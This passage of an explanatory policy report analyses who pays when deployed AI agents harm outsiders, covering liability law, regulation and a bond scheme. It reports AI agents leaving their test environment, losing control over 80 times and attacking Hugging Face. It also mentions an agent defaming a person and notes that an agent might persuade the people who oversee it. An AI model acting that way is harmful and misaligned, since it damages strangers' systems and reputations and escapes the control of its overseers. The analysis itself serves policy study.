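Fifty pull requests from an agent will not slow GitHub's servers. The maintainer who receives them can ask GitHub to enforce its terms of service, but has little prospect of compensation. A cap on submissions would help the maintainer more than any other outbound control, but it would give the firm almost no legal protection unless the agent sent enough requests to bring a system down.

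### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a firm from answering any of these claims by arguing that the agent acted by itself. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments, which plainly includes agents.

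The law therefore covers firms that only deploy someone else's model, as well as hobbyists like MJ Rathbun's operator. According to the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed the bill, while unions supported it. LegiScan's *CA AB316* records that the Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0.

Under AB 316, firms can still contest liability for what their agents do. Baker Botts, an American law firm, calls the law's prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so a deploying firm may blame the model's developer and vice versa. The claimant must still prove each part of the claim, including intent where the law requires it.

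AB 316 probably has a modest effect on the borne share, but it could still change the decision of a firm near the threshold. In the running example, the borne share is 0.24, just below the 0.25 at which the firm buys the $40,000 control. If the ban raised the chance of recovery from 0.8 to 0.9, the borne share would rise to 0.27 and the control would save the firm $41,600 a year, so the firm would buy it. AB 316 does not improve detection or attribution, so it would not change the decision of an operator whom nobody can find.

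### European product liability and the AI Act

The European Union's new product liability law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), removes the need to prove carelessness. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that it caused the damage. Courts can presume a defect in some cases, such as when a manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so an agent already on sale may remain under the old rules.

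*EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) notes that software, including online services and AI systems, counts as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* adds that the directive's recitals treat a developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A firm that only uses an agent usually isn't a manufacturer, but it can become one if it sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which would probably help the developers of software like OpenClaw.

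The directive compensates only natural persons, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability.

| Injured outsider | What the directive could cover | What it leaves out |
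|---|---|---|
| A person an agent defames | Medically recognised psychological harm | Damage to reputation, lost income that does not result from a covered injury |
| A company whose server an agent enters | Nothing, because a company is not a natural person | All its losses |
| A volunteer swamped by submissions | Personal files that the agent destroyed | Time spent reading and rejecting submissions |

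The directive therefore gives suppliers a reason to stop agents from wiping people's computers, but little reason to stop them from wasting people's time. Where the directive applies, a missing control could help a claimant show that an agent was defective. The claimant might argue that people are entitled to expect a consumer agent to refuse to delete a stranger's files.

The EU AI Act addresses deploying firms more directly. It defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Most of a deployer's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Deployers of these systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that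 an amending law had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Six months of logs would help outsiders when harm comes to light late, as it did with the false murder tip. But sales and coding agents are generally not high-risk, so the logging duty does not cover the agents that wrote to Ruiz or attacked Shambaugh. The Act's transparency rules apply more widely. Suppliers must design their systems so that anyone dealing directly with one knows it is AI, unless this is obvious. This supports the disclosure rule in policy B, though the duty falls mainly on the supplier and does not limit how often the agent writes.

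### What American regulators have done

American enforcement over agents' outbound acts has so far focused on the AI labs. In August 2026, Alabama and 14 other states with Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Priest, 2026), the states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the attack until it showed that it could run them responsibly.

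Alabama followed on 24 August with a subpoena for documents, as part of an investigation into whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports that the subpoena covers safety protocols, records of the models' behaviour and all damage from the attack. As of 18 September, the state said OpenAI had not handed over all the documents the state wanted (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*).

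Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. To call a practice unfair, it has to show substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Applying this test comes close to judging whether a control was worthwhile once everyone's gains and losses are counted, but the test was written for consumers, and the agency would have to fit an injured business or maintainer into it.

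California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI trained and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had left their test environment and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI had told the public that it ran such tests under strict control.

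IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two grounds for the suit: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. A nuisance claim fits cases where the people harmed are scattered outsiders, because the state can sue for all of them without first proving what each one lost. In the complaint, the attorney general makes a legal version of the externality argument, that people who use the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments.

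The missing controls are central to the case. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used an exploitable environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI told reporters that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and pointed to its technical report, an independent review, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. IBTimes UK reported when the suit was filed that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

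The penalty OpenAI faces is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant it proves responsible. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents over 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both OpenAI companies named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000. Counting each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would give $3.5 million for that attack alone. A court could instead count the misleading statements or the people they reached, which might make the penalty much larger.

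An order changing how OpenAI runs its tests could cost the company more than any of these sums. California also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition. That probably does not include Hugging Face's repair costs from the attack by OpenAI's agents, since OpenAI did not acquire that money. A victory for California might therefore make OpenAI more careful without compensating Hugging Face.

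The investigation has already improved detection. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the figure of more than 80 is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But the state also used OpenAI's own disclosures in its case, and seeing a firm's findings used against it may lead other companies to search for harm less thoroughly. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking for lower penalties when a firm finds, reports and repairs the harm before anyone else discovers it.

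### Strict liability and negligence

Economists compare negligence, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes only if it was careless, with strict liability, under which it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by Judge Learned Hand's formula: a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In the running example, the control costs $40,000 and prevents $80,000 a year in expected harm to outsiders, so a firm that leaves it out is negligent under this formula.

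The table shows the firm's yearly cost under each rule, including its own expected losses, assuming that a court would never find a firm negligent if it has the control.

| Rule | Cost without the control | Cost with the control | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to outsiders | $25,000 | $45,000 | Declines |
| Strict liability, borne share 0.24 | $49,000 | $49,800 | Declines |
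| Negligence, with victims of a careless firm recovering 24% | $49,000 | $45,000 | Buys |
| Strict liability, victims always recover in full | $125,000 | $65,000 | Buys |

At the same rate of recovery, a negligence rule gives a firm more reason to adopt the control than strict liability does, because a firm that has adopted it is no longer liable. Under strict liability, the firm still pays for incidents that the control fails to prevent.

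The advantage depends on whether victims can prove what the firm left out. If having to prove carelessness lowers the chance of recovery from 0.8 to below two thirds, the firm again declines the control. The firm holds the logs and settings that would show whether an allowlist was enforced or in audit mode, and a stranger may never see them. *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, an SC Media commentary by Ziv Karliner, whose company sells security for agents, recommends logs that reconstruct what an agent tried and what was allowed or blocked. Such logs would also help a court, provided the firm had to keep them and hand them over.

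Strict liability has a different advantage in that it affects how much a firm uses agents. Even with the control, the agent in the example causes outsiders $20,000 a year in expected harm. Suppose it earns the firm $10,000 a year after the firm's own costs. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing and keeps running the agent, even though the expected harm exceeds the profit. Under strict liability with full recovery, the firm would switch the agent off. At a borne share of 0.24, however, the firm would pay only $4,800 of the $10,000 it earns and would keep running the agent, so strict liability helps here only if victims usually find the firm and win.

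A court could raise the firm's payment to account for harm to victims who recover nothing. If victims recover in 24% of cases, multiplying each award by about 4.2 would make the average payment equal to the average harm. Punitive damages can have this effect, but courts usually reserve them for serious misconduct, and few courts would know the recovery rate accurately enough to choose the multiplier.

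### Firms that cannot pay

A large damages award does not deter a firm that cannot pay it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is "judgment-proof" when the harm it can cause exceeds its assets. Since it cannot lose more than it has, it treats any larger harm as no worse than one equal to its assets, and takes too little care.

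Suppose a control that protects only outsiders, such as a tested limit on scanning other people's systems, costs $40,000 and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 million harm from 5% to 1%. Suppose also that victims win whenever the firm is liable. Under strict liability, a firm with assets A below $2 million saves 0.04 × A in expected liability by buying the control, so it buys only if A is more than $1 million. Under negligence, a firm with the control owes nothing, so it saves 0.05 × A and buys if A is more than $800,000. Negligence therefore leads somewhat poorer firms to buy the control, as Shavell found in his more general model, but neither rule gives a firm worth $200,000 enough reason to buy it.

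Agents probably make it more common for those who cause harm to be unable to pay for it. A two-person company can send as many messages as a large sales department, and a hobbyist can run an agent that attacks a stranger's reputation. A rich company can also put its agent in a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary fail if a large claim arrives. Victims can sometimes get a court to hold the parent company liable, but this is difficult. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets would deal with the problem more directly, but would also exclude some small firms whose agents would have done no harm.

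### A bond in exchange for capped liability

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a scheme in which a deployer posts a bond before its agent runs, and the people affected decide whether the agent may run. The deployer can lose no more than the bond if the agent stays within approved limits, called an envelope, but faces unlimited liability if the agent goes outside them. The paper develops the scheme mathematically and reports no trial of it.

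Each round begins with an independent safety limit on the agent's computing power. The deployer posts its bond, and verified people who expect to gain or lose from the agent contribute a special currency for or against it. The scheme takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots on each side and squares each total. If five supporters give 4 units each and one opponent gives 36, the supporters score (5 × 2)² = 100 and the opponent scores 36. The supporters are ahead although they gave only 20 units in total, because the formula favours a broad group over one rich participant.

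If support is high enough and exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent receives a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. The chip enforces this limit and produces evidence of which model ran, how much computing it used, whether it stayed in its sandbox and whether it used only permitted tools. A separate process, with a right of appeal, decides whether the agent caused harm, and if it did, the deployer loses the bond.

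In slightly simplified notation, the deployer's payoff is

u = D(π − ΛH) − L(1 − E) − k

D, E and H are each 1 or 0. D is 1 if the scheme authorises the agent, E is 1 if the agent stays inside the envelope, and H is 1 if the process confirms harm. The agent earns the deployer π, the bond is Λ, the cost of posting it is k, and L is the unlimited liability outside the envelope. For an authorised agent inside the envelope, the L term disappears, so the deployer can lose at most Λ plus k.

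Whether a firm would join depends on how much liability it faces otherwise. Suppose that the envelope requires the $40,000 control from the running example, the bond is $500,000, posting it costs $10,000 a year, and the process confirms 80% of incidents. The firm's yearly cost inside the scheme is then:

- $40,000 for the control
- $5,000 in its own expected losses
- $4,000 in expected loss of the bond
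- $10,000 for posting the bond

A firm in the scheme pays a total of $59,000. Outside it, a firm with a borne share of 0.24 under strict liability pays $49,000, so it will not join, since a cap on liability is worth little to a firm that rarely has to pay. The firm would join only if its borne share exceeded 0.7. Below that level, it would do better to stay out, with or without buying the control, and risk liability in court.

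The cap is worth more to a firm when claims are very large. If an incident could cost outsiders $20 million instead of $2 million, a firm with enough money to pay would join at any borne share above 0.07. But its victims could then receive at most $500,000, or 2.5% of their loss.

Chandra and colleagues recognise that few commercial deployers would adopt the scheme for its own sake. They suggest that a regulator could require it for some high-impact agents, a cooperative or city could adopt it for an agent its members share, or a laboratory could use a reduced version internally. A requirement could be worthwhile even if no firm would volunteer. In the original example, the scheme cuts the total yearly cost to everyone from $125,000 to $75,000. Requiring the control without the bond would cut it to $65,000, so the bond adds $10,000 a year to ensure that some money is available for victims.

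The scheme pays the bond only to harmed people who had contributed against the agent beforehand. Ruiz had never heard of the sales agent before it wrote to her, so she would receive nothing. The proposal suits a known group, such as the residents served by a city's resource-allocation agent, and the paper rates the fit as strong for agents that maintain shared open-source software. A project like matplotlib could use the scheme to govern its own agent, but not an agent sent by a stranger.

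The paper also acknowledges that the scheme's accountability half does not work where harm is diffuse, delayed or contested, and that irreversible harm needs strict safety limits instead. The scheme's main unsolved problem is that a capable agent might persuade the people who vote on it. A sales agent's job, for example, is already to persuade people.

### Losses too small for a lawsuit

If each of the inventory firm's 212 daily emails wastes 50 cents' worth of a stranger's time, the agent costs outsiders $26,500 over 250 working days. The harm is easy to detect and trace to the firm, because every recipient sees the message and the firm wants them to know its name. But the loss is spread over as many as 53,000 people, none of whom would sue over 50 cents, so the firm bears almost none of it.

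Lawyers can sometimes combine small claims into a class action, but email recipients have no claim to combine under the CAN-SPAM Act. Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation has an advantage over lawsuits where victims are unlikely to sue or injurers cannot pay in full. Both conditions hold for many agents. A regulator could fine a firm for ignoring refusals without proving the harm from each email, and could test for violations by opting out from a few addresses.

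Regulation has its own weakness, because the regulator has to know which precautions are sensible, and the right limit on messages depends on the agent's task. Rules about refusals are safer to write in advance than rules about message volume, because a person who says no has made clear that they don't want more messages, which the regulator can't know beforehand.

### Protection for firms that follow a checklist

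A safe harbour removes or limits a firm's legal liability if the firm meets stated conditions. It gives firms certainty and spares courts from judging every technical decision. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and given developers of certified systems some protection against claims for personal injury and property damage. The protection was for developers, not the firms that deploy their products, and did not cover claims for defamation or wasted time. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct, but would not have imposed outbound limits on AI agents.

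A certifier can test in an afternoon whether a sandbox blocks unlisted destinations, but needs much longer to learn whether a firm respects informal refusals. A checklist may therefore favour network allowlists, which most firms already have reason to buy for their own protection. The evidence that Chandra and colleagues would collect from hardware has the same bias. An agent could still defame somebody while staying in its sandbox and using only its permitted email tool.

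A badly designed safe harbour could lead firms to drop a control that ordinary liability would have led them to adopt. For example, suppose a limit on how often an agent may submit requests to other companies' systems costs $5,000 a year and prevents $20,000 a year in damage from overload. With a borne share of 0.3, the limit saves the firm $6,000 a year in liability, so the firm adopts it. If a new law then excuses every firm that has an allowlist from liability, the borne share for this damage falls to zero and the firm drops the limit, even though an allowlist does not prevent overload at permitted destinations.

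Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting a firm's liability to a group of outsiders only if the firm has adopted the control that protects that group. Tested network isolation could limit liability for break-ins, while limiting liability for overload or unwanted messages would require a cap across all the firm's agents and a working list of refusals.
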